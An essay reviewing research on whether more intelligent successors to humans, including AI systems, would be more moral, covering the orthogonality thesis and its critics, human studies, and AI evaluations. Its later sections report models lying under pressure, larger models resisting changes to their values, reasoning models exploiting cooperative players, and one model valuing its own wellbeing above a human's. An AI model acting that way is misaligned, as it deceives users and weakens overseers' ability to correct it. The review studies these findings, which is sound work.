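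Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest two things that could provide it. The arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a good experience might itself incline a being to believe that the experience was good. Better arguments could influence any successor open to them, but good experiences would influence only successors that could have them.

The game of Go is a good example of different learners being drawn to the same answers. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, yet it rediscovered several corner sequences that humans had developed long before, and later preferred some new ones. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) uses AlphaGo to explain how an AI system might develop its own ethics, which humans could learn from as professional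 players have learned from AlphaGo's moves.

But Go has a score, and humans and programs both kept the moves that helped them win, so they had good reason to arrive at some of the same ones. Nobody has found a test of success in ethics that does not already assume some moral view. Convergence would not prove that a moral view was true, either. Beings could agree because they had the same training, or because they had all adopted a persuasive but false idea.

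### Intelligence and moral attitudes in humans

If greater intelligence leads people to truer moral beliefs, the beliefs of more intelligent people should already differ from those of others in a consistent direction. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) compared general intelligence at age 10 with social attitudes at age 30 in 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Opposition to racism, support for working women, social liberalism and trust in democracy tended to go together, so the study treated them as signs of one underlying trait. Childhood intelligence was strongly associated with this trait, and the association was very similar for men and women.

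The attitudes cannot have caused the test results, which came twenty years earlier. Intelligence is harder to separate from education, because qualifications accounted for part of the association. Bright children may have reasoned their way to liberal views as students, or they may have picked up the views of the people around them. In another country, they might have picked up very different views. In Germany, for example, Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler became chancellor.

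Intelligent people's economic views also make it harder to treat the result as evidence of moral insight. *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?* analysed two British cohorts of more than 7,100 people each. Those with higher intelligence at 10 or 11 were more economically conservative in their early thirties, even after the researchers allowed for sex, parents' social class and childhood behaviour problems. The standardised effects were 0.20 and 0.26, so a child who scored higher than 84 per cent of their peers would, on average, become more economically conservative than about 58 to 60 per cent of them. Education again accounted for part of the effect.

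Anyone who takes the first result as evidence that social liberalism is correct should presumably take the second as evidence for economic conservatism. Some libertarians would accept both. But a simpler explanation for the second is that intelligent people tend to earn more and so have more to lose from redistribution.

Liberal attitudes may not form a single trait. Schoon et al. (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, studied 8,804 Britons born in 1958 and found that political trust was relatively independent of liberal social attitudes. Deary and colleagues had treated trust in democracy as part of the same trait as those attitudes.

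Intelligence also helps people defend what they already believe. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list reasons on both sides of questions such as whether more money would improve schools. Those with higher IQs thought of more reasons for their own side, but not for the other.

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not, but this is easy to miss because 223 is by far the largest number. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to notice it. When similar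 figures were about gun control and crime, their skill helped them mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones.

Attempts to repeat that finding have had mixed results. Other research suggests that intelligence has little effect on how strongly people favour their own side. That would still be a problem for the premise, because successors could reason much better than humans without being any fairer to views they disliked.

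*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites research on political reasoning to reject what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values. The paper points out that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. It also argues that people learn moral rules from their culture without knowing which are essential to cooperation and which are arbitrary, because the punishment for breaking either kind can be the same.

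This is good evidence that ordinary education does not end moral disagreement. It is weaker evidence about ideal conditions that no human has experienced, such as a million years of careful thought by a mind without human biases. Leibo and colleagues also go too far when they decline to assume convergence even on factual questions. Chemists all over the world use the same periodic table despite their very different religions and politics.

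Their practical conclusion does not depend on that stronger claim. People who disagree deeply can share a city because they have courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise. Successors and humans might similarly agree on a border without agreeing on ethics, though they would need some way to enforce the agreement.

### Whether posthumans would agree with humans more than AI systems would

Posthumans would begin with human feelings, so in the walking model their views would at first stay closer to human views than an AI system's would. Suppose that posthumans start with the same views as humans, that an AI system starts 100 steps away, and that nothing pulls any of them towards a shared view. After 100 periods of reflection, the typical gap would be about 14 steps between humans and posthumans, and about 101 between humans and the AI system. After 100,000 periods, the gaps would be about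 447 and 458 steps, so the common starting point would hardly matter.

The model may be too favorable to posthumans, because it assumes they change no faster than humans do. Some posthumans might upload themselves and rewrite their own feelings, which could change their values more in a day than reflection would in a century. Different groups might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, so some groups' values could end up much further from human values than others.

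Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common view that humans would converge on the same moral views while AI systems would not. They think shared human preferences are too weak to bring everyone to exactly the same view, and that anything strong enough to do so, such as much better arguments for one view, would probably influence AI systems too. This seems right for exact agreement. But rough agreement that pain is bad, or that parents should not lose their children, may need little more than ordinary human feelings. Posthumans who kept those feelings would probably still agree with humans about these things, whether or not there are any moral truths.

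Developers train many AI systems on human writing, so these systems do not start from a random point either. One participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* proposes that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good and are not merely mirroring human values. If a system trained on human writing reached human moral conclusions, it would be hard to tell whether it had discovered the truth or copied what it read. Agreement would be much better evidence of truth if it came from a system that had learned without human moral opinions, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games.

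Lu proposes that to have an ethics of its own, an AI system must work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks present language models cannot do the first of these. A system that met all three conditions could move away from human values because it could revise what humans had taught it.

Lu also argues that ethical theories designed for humans may need substantial revision before they apply to AI systems. For example, some realists think that moral truths are truths about what makes human lives go well. An AI system could know all of those truths, as a beekeeper knows what is good for bees, but it would not follow that the system had any duty to provide what is good for humans.

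Sekatskaya suggests that humans and AI systems might also come to share values through something like convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately because both need to swim fast. Similarly, intelligent social beings might develop similar norms because groups without them fall apart. This is easier to believe than convergence on a complete moral theory, since it requires only that different beings face similar problems. But her main example is a rule against killing members of one's own group. Successors that cooperated only with each other could follow that rule without counting humans as members.

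## Whether knowing what is right leads to doing it

A successor could know how it ought to treat humans and still treat them badly. Someone who cheats an elderly relative out of her savings usually knows that it is wrong. The ethical argument for peaceful separation therefore depends on its second premise, that successors will act on their moral beliefs. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone would not guarantee that they will.

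### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent being might want only to count the grains of sand on one island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is literally false, because a few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. An agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay clever for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will not achieve much. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies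 this, he argues, has to believe that for some such goal, a society could spend a million years and vast resources trying to build an efficient agent with that goal and would have to fail, which is hard to believe of a goal like making paperclips.

Armstrong's argument is about which agents can exist, not which ones anybody will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that people confuse this claim with two stronger ones: that advanced AI has a substantial chance of being hostile, and that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people thought the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. These samples are tiny, but the name "orthogonality" invites the stronger reading, because many people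 take it to mean "uncorrelated".

Every superintelligence that anyone ever builds could be kind even if the orthogonality thesis is true, just as almost every car has brakes because drivers want to stop, even though engineers could build one without them. The thesis contradicts the view that intelligence guarantees good conduct, but it is compatible with expecting successors to behave well because their makers will work hard to ensure it, or because posthumans will start with human consciences. Bostrom also warns that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans.

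Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral understanding, so it allows for a superintelligence that understands ethics better than anyone. David Hume thought that beliefs never move people to act without a desire. If he was right, moral knowledge could not change what an agent wanted unless the agent already wanted to be moral. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, and points out that even if moral beliefs do motivate an agent, its other desires might be stronger. The agent might also be superb at planning but lack some faculty that people need to grasp moral facts. The thesis would then hold, but only without the usual assumption that a superintelligence would surpass humans at everything, including ethics.

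### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse people who warn about superintelligence of using "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine something like a human mind but far better at everything. When they say that it could have any goal, they imagine a brilliant planner that never asks whether its goal makes sense. Müller and Cannon call these general and instrumental intelligence. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

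1. A system would need general intelligence to escape human control.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, including on ethical grounds, and to revise them.
3. Humans have this ability, and they sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones.
4. So nobody should assume, without further argument, that a superintelligence could have any goal whatever.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a superhuman Go program. According to the usual warnings, it could work out that bribing its opponent, or killing all humans, would help it win. They ask why a program capable of those thoughts could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

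Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider that thought and reject it. He imagines a machine that wants to make paperclips and wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it still wants paperclips, it asks which goal would lead to more of them. The answer is nearly always the goal it already has. The machine has reflected on its goal without any failure of intelligence. On this view, all of its thinking is instrumental, including its thinking about goals.

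Dung similarly argues that an agent may be able to revise its goals but have no motive to. Dung's example is a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a good reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because he might then change sides and leave his old team a player short.

There are exceptions, in which an agent's current goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. The captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine obeys, but will smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others check that it has done so, because nobody would otherwise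 make deals with it. Humans would benefit if their successors did this, but the successors would have that motive only while they wanted something from partners who might refuse.

Häggström's reply works best for an agent with a single, clear goal. He admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes an agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which is part of what his opponents dispute. Most people want many things that conflict, and often find out what they want by trying it. Häggström regards this as confusion, not as a sign of greater intelligence. His closest human equivalent to the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his own mother to pay for heroin.

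Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise either. This is not very convincing, because a hunger striker is willing to starve for a cause. Dung argues more convincingly that AI systems may get their goals from a process that has little to do with their reasoning, even if humans do not.

Müller and Cannon are right that a highly intelligent agent could question its goals, but this would improve its conduct only if it already cared about something that made those goals look bad. Posthumans with ordinary consciences would care about such things, and so might an AI system whose training had given it many different concerns, but a machine that wanted only paperclips would not.

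### Whether a coherent mind would become ethical

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that even the paperclip machine might end up caring about others. He does so mostly with assumptions that Bostrom accepts. The argument has five steps:

1. Makers cannot write a complex final goal into a program in full detail.
2. A superintelligence with a complex goal would therefore have to learn what that goal was.
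3. It would learn this by making its aims and beliefs fit together as well as possible.
4. In doing so, it would find no sharp line between its own aims and those of its makers, or between its makers' aims and everyone else's.
5. Making all those aims fit together is, or is close to, ethical reasoning.

A machine that is to make as many paperclips as possible has to know what counts as a paperclip, including whether staples do and whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long does. It also has to know whether a paperclip counts if it will never hold paper together because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. If only useful paperclips count, the machine has a reason to leave some people alive.

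Learning a final goal is puzzling, because learning needs a standard of success. If a machine drops one goal because it fails by some other standard, then that standard seems to have been its real goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, because it is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people learn what they really want this way. When Scrooge comes to value good company more than money, we think he has improved and not merely changed.

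Petersen uses personal identity to extend the demand for coherence to other people's aims. A program can copy itself, so it may be unclear whether the program that made a plan or a descendant will carry it out. A sensible program would plan for its descendants' aims as though they were its own. It would see that its makers had planned for it in the same way, and would treat their intentions as evidence of what its goal was. Its makers are connected to other people in turn, so those people's aims would have to fit in as well.

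Petersen illustrates how incoherence would affect a planner with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. Bostrom thinks such a man could be highly intelligent even if his preference is irrational. Petersen answers with the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman named Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A good planner would avoid this kind of conflict with her future self.

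The example is a good objection to preferences that change with the day of the week, but an agent can be cruel every day without inconsistency. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. So the argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which is the least convincing. An exact copy of a program shares the program's aims, but a human does not, and that difference matters even if there is no sharp line between one program and the next. People also know that their parents had plans for them, and most do not feel obliged to follow those plans.

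Petersen could reply that a machine still working out its aims has no settled ones to set against human aims. That is a fair point, but it would protect humans only if the aims the machine finally settled on gave enough weight to human wishes. He also allows that the argument would fail for a simple goal, such as making objects of an exactly specified alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, which is roughly the result of giving each of the five steps a 79 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

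### Whether moral truth would motivate whoever knew it

Another argument gives moral truth the power to move anyone who discovers it. Häggström sets it out, although he is sceptical of it himself:

1. Moral realism is correct.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which moral claims are true.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

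He calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three are true, his own argument about the paperclip machine mostly fails, because the machine would give up its goal once it discovered a better one.

The third premise is a very strong form of moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. That motivation may not be enough to produce the act. A man who thinks he ought to visit his lonely mother may feel guilty and still go to the pub. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A successor might not meet that condition.

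Most metaethicists favour realism, but the 2020 PhilPapers survey found them divided over internalism, as Dung reports:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism | 65.35 |
| | Moral anti-realism | 25.88 |
| Do moral judgements necessarily motivate? | Internalism | 41.18 |
| | Externalism | 44.80 |

Even if every internalist in the survey was also a realist, only 41 per cent of respondents would hold both views. The figure would be about 27 per cent if the two answers were unrelated, and lower still if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. These are shares of philosophers, not probabilities, but they show that the argument depends on a combination of views that most specialists reject or doubt.

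Dung's main objection would apply even if every philosopher were an internalist. It concerns the amoralist, a person who understands morality but does not care about it. An example would be a professor who has written an excellent paper arguing that anyone who can easily rescue a drowning child must do so. She walks past a child drowning in a pond and says she ought to help, but she feels no wish to and goes home.

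She does not rescue the child, whichever theory of moral motivation is right, but the theories explain this differently. Externalists can accept that she sincerely judges that she ought to help and that the judgement does not motivate her. Strict internalists have to deny this. They may think that she does not fully understand the word "ought", or that she means only that other people would call it her duty. Those who accept the weaker, conditional kind of internalism can agree that she makes a real moral judgement, and explain her indifference by saying that she is not practically rational.

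Internalism is therefore a view about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that people who talk and write well about ethics will behave well. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

The case for peaceful separation needs both premises, so it fails whether externalism or strict internalism is true. If externalism is true, successors like the professor have true moral beliefs but do not act on them, so the second premise is false. If strict internalism is true, they do not really have those beliefs, so the first premise is false.

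A moral realist might answer that the professor has never really understood what is bad about a child drowning, and that a superintelligence would not miss something so important. Dung replies that, on internalist accounts, she fails to make a real moral judgement because her words do not motivate her, not because she is unintelligent. The realist would need to show that nobody can be brilliant at science, strategy and engineering without the insight that would motivate them. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it, but the question is still open.

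Häggström concludes that, since nobody knows whether the three premises are true, it is sensible to give them some probability, which lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence without removing it. He also describes a possibility, suggested to him by Armstrong, between the orthogonality thesis and a single moral truth. Agents that reflect on their goals might end up at one of several stable sets of values, as rain falling on different sides of a mountain runs into different valleys. Even a very thoughtful successor's conduct would then depend a great deal on the values it started with.

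### Whether some abilities require certain goals

Dung thinks opponents of the orthogonality thesis would do better to show that agents can learn certain abilities only if they have certain goals. Current training methods give some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, including a foolish one. Some programs that play video games have become very good at collecting points by going round in circles forever.

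But a video game is a narrow task. Nobody knows whether developers could use any reward they chose to train a system to run a company, do research and negotiate with strangers. If only some rewards would work, intelligence would indirectly limit an agent's goals. Dung also doubts that the comparison applies to every kind of AI. Some systems learn mainly by copying examples, and it is harder to say what final goals they would have, if any.

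*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that the limit could arise because predicting how people behave in groups might be much harder without some real sense of social responsibility. Railton's hypothesis about moral sensitivity would have a similar effect. Psychopaths are an obvious objection, since some of them manipulate people very well, but the essay replies that even they may not lack social instincts entirely. A more serious problem for peaceful separation is that the required feelings might cover only a narrow group. An AI system that learned to cooperate by working with a million copies of itself might need to care only about those copies.

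### How people who study ethics behave

If moral reflection reliably improved conduct, people who did it for a living should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and staying in touch with their mothers. They compared some of the answers with direct evidence, for instance by checking voting records and sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

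Ethicists had stricter opinions than other professors on some questions but did not clearly behave better on any of them. Sixty per cent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. Yet 37 per cent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of professors in other departments.

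Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, but they reported eating less meat.

These results are evidence against a strong link between moral reflection and conduct, but a weaker link is still possible. Some people may become ethicists because they find moral questions difficult, and might have behaved worse in another career. The surveys also compare professors with other professors, so all the groups were probably intelligent and had thought about right and wrong.

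A controlled trial is better evidence of cause and effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, discussed the topic in a 50-minute class, and could watch a related video. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

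In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other students. The short course therefore seems to have changed some students' behaviour as well as their opinions, though most kept buying meat. It is unclear whether the arguments caused the change, because the students also watched a video and took part in a discussion. Most of them presumably disliked cruelty to animals already, and the class may have worked by connecting that feeling to the meat they ate. The trial is therefore encouraging about posthumans who keep human sympathy, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that never had any.

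### Intelligence and cooperation

Intelligence might improve conduct in a different way, by helping people see when being good benefits them. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They divided people into higher- and lower-scoring groups using a reasoning test. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both betray.

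The groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, the more intelligent groups came to cooperate most of the time, while the others cooperated much less often. Friendliness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects.

In an earlier working paper, the researchers reported that the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others when each game was likely to end sooner. This suggests that intelligence helped the players notice when cooperation was profitable but did not make them kinder.

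Whether cooperation or betrayal earns more depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose each player earns 3 points a round while both cooperate. A player who betrays the other earns 5 points in that round, but the other then refuses to cooperate again, and both earn 1 point in each later round. If each round has a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, a game lasts four rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 12 points, and betrayal at the start earns 5 + 3 = 8. If the chance of another round is only 25 per cent, cooperating earns an average of 4 points and betrayal about 5.3.

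The calculation also assumes that the victim can retaliate. If the victim cannot, and the betrayer can take 5 points in every round, betrayal earns 20 points in the longer game, so a clever selfish player will betray. Intelligence may therefore help successors cooperate with one another, but, like trade, it would protect humans from selfish successors only while humans had something to withhold.

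### Why intelligent machines seem trustworthy

Many people naturally expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine experiments on this expectation with 3,895 people. In one, 362 British adults read about either an AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom becoming far more intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. The text defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, so it didn't indicate what the character's goals would be.

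Participants reasonably expected the change to bring more moral competence, meaning the ability to know moral norms, predict the good and bad effects of actions and explain moral judgements. But they also expected more moral motivation, meaning more concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Expected motivation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.6 for Tom. Participants trusted OmegaAI much more after the change, but their trust in Tom hardly changed.

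In another of the experiments, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what effect the increase in intelligence would have. The participants expected both characters to become more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, because a well-meaning agent can do more damage by mistake if it is more capable.

The experiments measured beliefs about machines, not how machines behave, so they can't show that the expectation is wrong. But participants formed it without any information about the machine's goals, so its popularity is poor evidence that intelligent successors would be good. The expectation could also be dangerous, because people might give a successor more power based on its intelligence alone, before learning its goals.

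## Whether more capable AI systems behave better

People tend to expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral, and of the candidate successors to humans, only AI systems can be used to test that expectation now. AI companies release stronger systems every few months, and researchers can give the old and new ones the same tasks. Most of the systems they test are language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Recent ones can also operate other software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

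Researchers have measured how well AI models answer questions about what someone ought to do (moral judgement), which outcomes they choose when asked (stated values), and what they do when they have a job to finish or points to win (conduct). Better judgement would support the premise that successors will hold truer moral beliefs. Only better conduct would support the further premise that successors will act on those beliefs.

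### Moral judgement

Models improved quickly at simple moral questions. A common early test was the ETHICS dataset, a large collection of cases with moral judgements from online workers. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised wrongdoing in these cases better than the older GPT-3. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and concluded that teaching models what most people value is not the main difficulty in AI ethics.

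*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023) gave each model a dilemma and a moral policy, and checked whether the model's answer followed from the policy. When the policy was to judge actions by their consequences, GPT-3 averaged 64 per cent, two later versions of it 72 and 97 per cent, and GPT-4 100 per cent. But newer models did not always score higher, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released shortly before GPT-4, averaged 50 per cent.

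In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues showed Americans advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But the ratings only show that the advice seemed good to members of the public, and fluent writing can make poor advice seem good.

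Other researchers have scored the reasoning as well as the verdict. *Informed AI Regulation* (2024), an audit of several chatbots, found GPT-4's moral reasoning the most robust, largely because it named the principles behind each option. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built a much more detailed test, *MoReBench* (2025), which has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts, such as considerations a good answer should mention. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it met the criteria.

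The likely explanation is that GPT-3 often misunderstood what it read, so improving at language was enough to bring its answers much closer to human ones. Once a model understands the question, improving at science or programming seems to add less. The tests also score models against human opinion, so a model with a moral insight that the experts lacked might even lose marks for it. The results therefore show that AI systems can learn what people think is right, but they can't show that the systems are discovering moral truths that people have missed.

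### Stated values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a system of values behind models' answers. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which one they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B.

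Larger models gave more consistent answers. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, the agreement is not evidence of moral truth.

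Some of these consistent values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of some humans. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

These exchange rates depend heavily on how Mazeika and colleagues calculated them. They assumed that the value a model puts on *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, and estimated *a* and *b* separately for each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between their people is

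e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*).

A rate of ten to one therefore requires a gap of about 2.3*a* between the two *b*s. With the same gap and half the *a*, the rate would be a hundred to one. If a model hardly distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 1,000, *a* is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a very high exchange rate. GPT-4o's figures may partly reflect too little sensitivity to the number of people saved, which is a different fault from placing a low value on American lives.

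Another weakness is that the models had to choose one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent. But there was no way to answer that two groups of people mattered equally, so any slight leaning would decide a model's answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated preferences on cultural questions varied greatly with the format of the question.

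Other results from *Utility Engineering* matter more for peaceful separation. Larger models disliked outcomes in which AI systems gained power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which would help humans if those values were good but would make bad values harder to correct.

A model's stated values imperfectly predict what it will do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on questionnaires about morality, sexism and racism with their behaviour in practical tasks, such as advising people on dilemmas. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases higher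 scores were associated with less of the corresponding behaviour.

### Cooperation

Economic games are a simple way to observe conduct because players can gain points at other players' expense. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses them to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and are usually better at mathematics and planning.

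In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Every player gets back half a point for each point put in, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their own points. The researchers had each model play this game and a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model cooperated.

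| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning | Public goods: ordinary | Public goods: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

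Cooperation collapsed in the OpenAI and Google models but hardly changed in Claude. DeepSeek's ordinary model had rarely cooperated in the first place.

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models were also trained differently. Another experiment by Li and Shirado avoids this problem by using only GPT-4o. The model cooperated in 96 per cent of games when it answered immediately, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included a reminder to "ensure self-interest". Such reminders may be the main reason that reasoning made the model less cooperative.

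Refusing to cooperate in these games is not clearly bad either, since someone playing for points may reasonably try to win them. The dictator game is a better test of generosity, because one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Reasoning models gave away 28 to 42 per cent on average, and ordinary models 41 to 50 per cent. People give about 28 per cent, according to a 2011 review by Christoph Engel. Reasoning made the models less generous, but they still gave about as much as people do, or more.

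Reasoning did not even reliably increase the models' own earnings. When the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players by taking advantage of their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Unlike the more intelligent humans in experiments by Proto and colleagues, o1 apparently did not learn that cooperation was profitable.

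In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Before each round, they could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, while five reasoning models or settings contributed 5.4 to 12.6. Humans in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3.

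More reasoning did not reduce cooperation in every model. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. It also punished other players more, which probably explains why it earned least at the highest setting. All the models in both sets of experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, so the models of late 2026 may play quite differently.

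### Honesty under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models would say things they did not believe. They asked each model neutral questions, such as what the poverty rate in the United States is, to find out what it believed. Separately, they gave it a reason to say something false. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, so honest mistakes were excluded. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six kinds of situation, which include inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and defending an earlier false statement.

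Ten well-known models lied at rates ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings) but to be less honest (−0.60).

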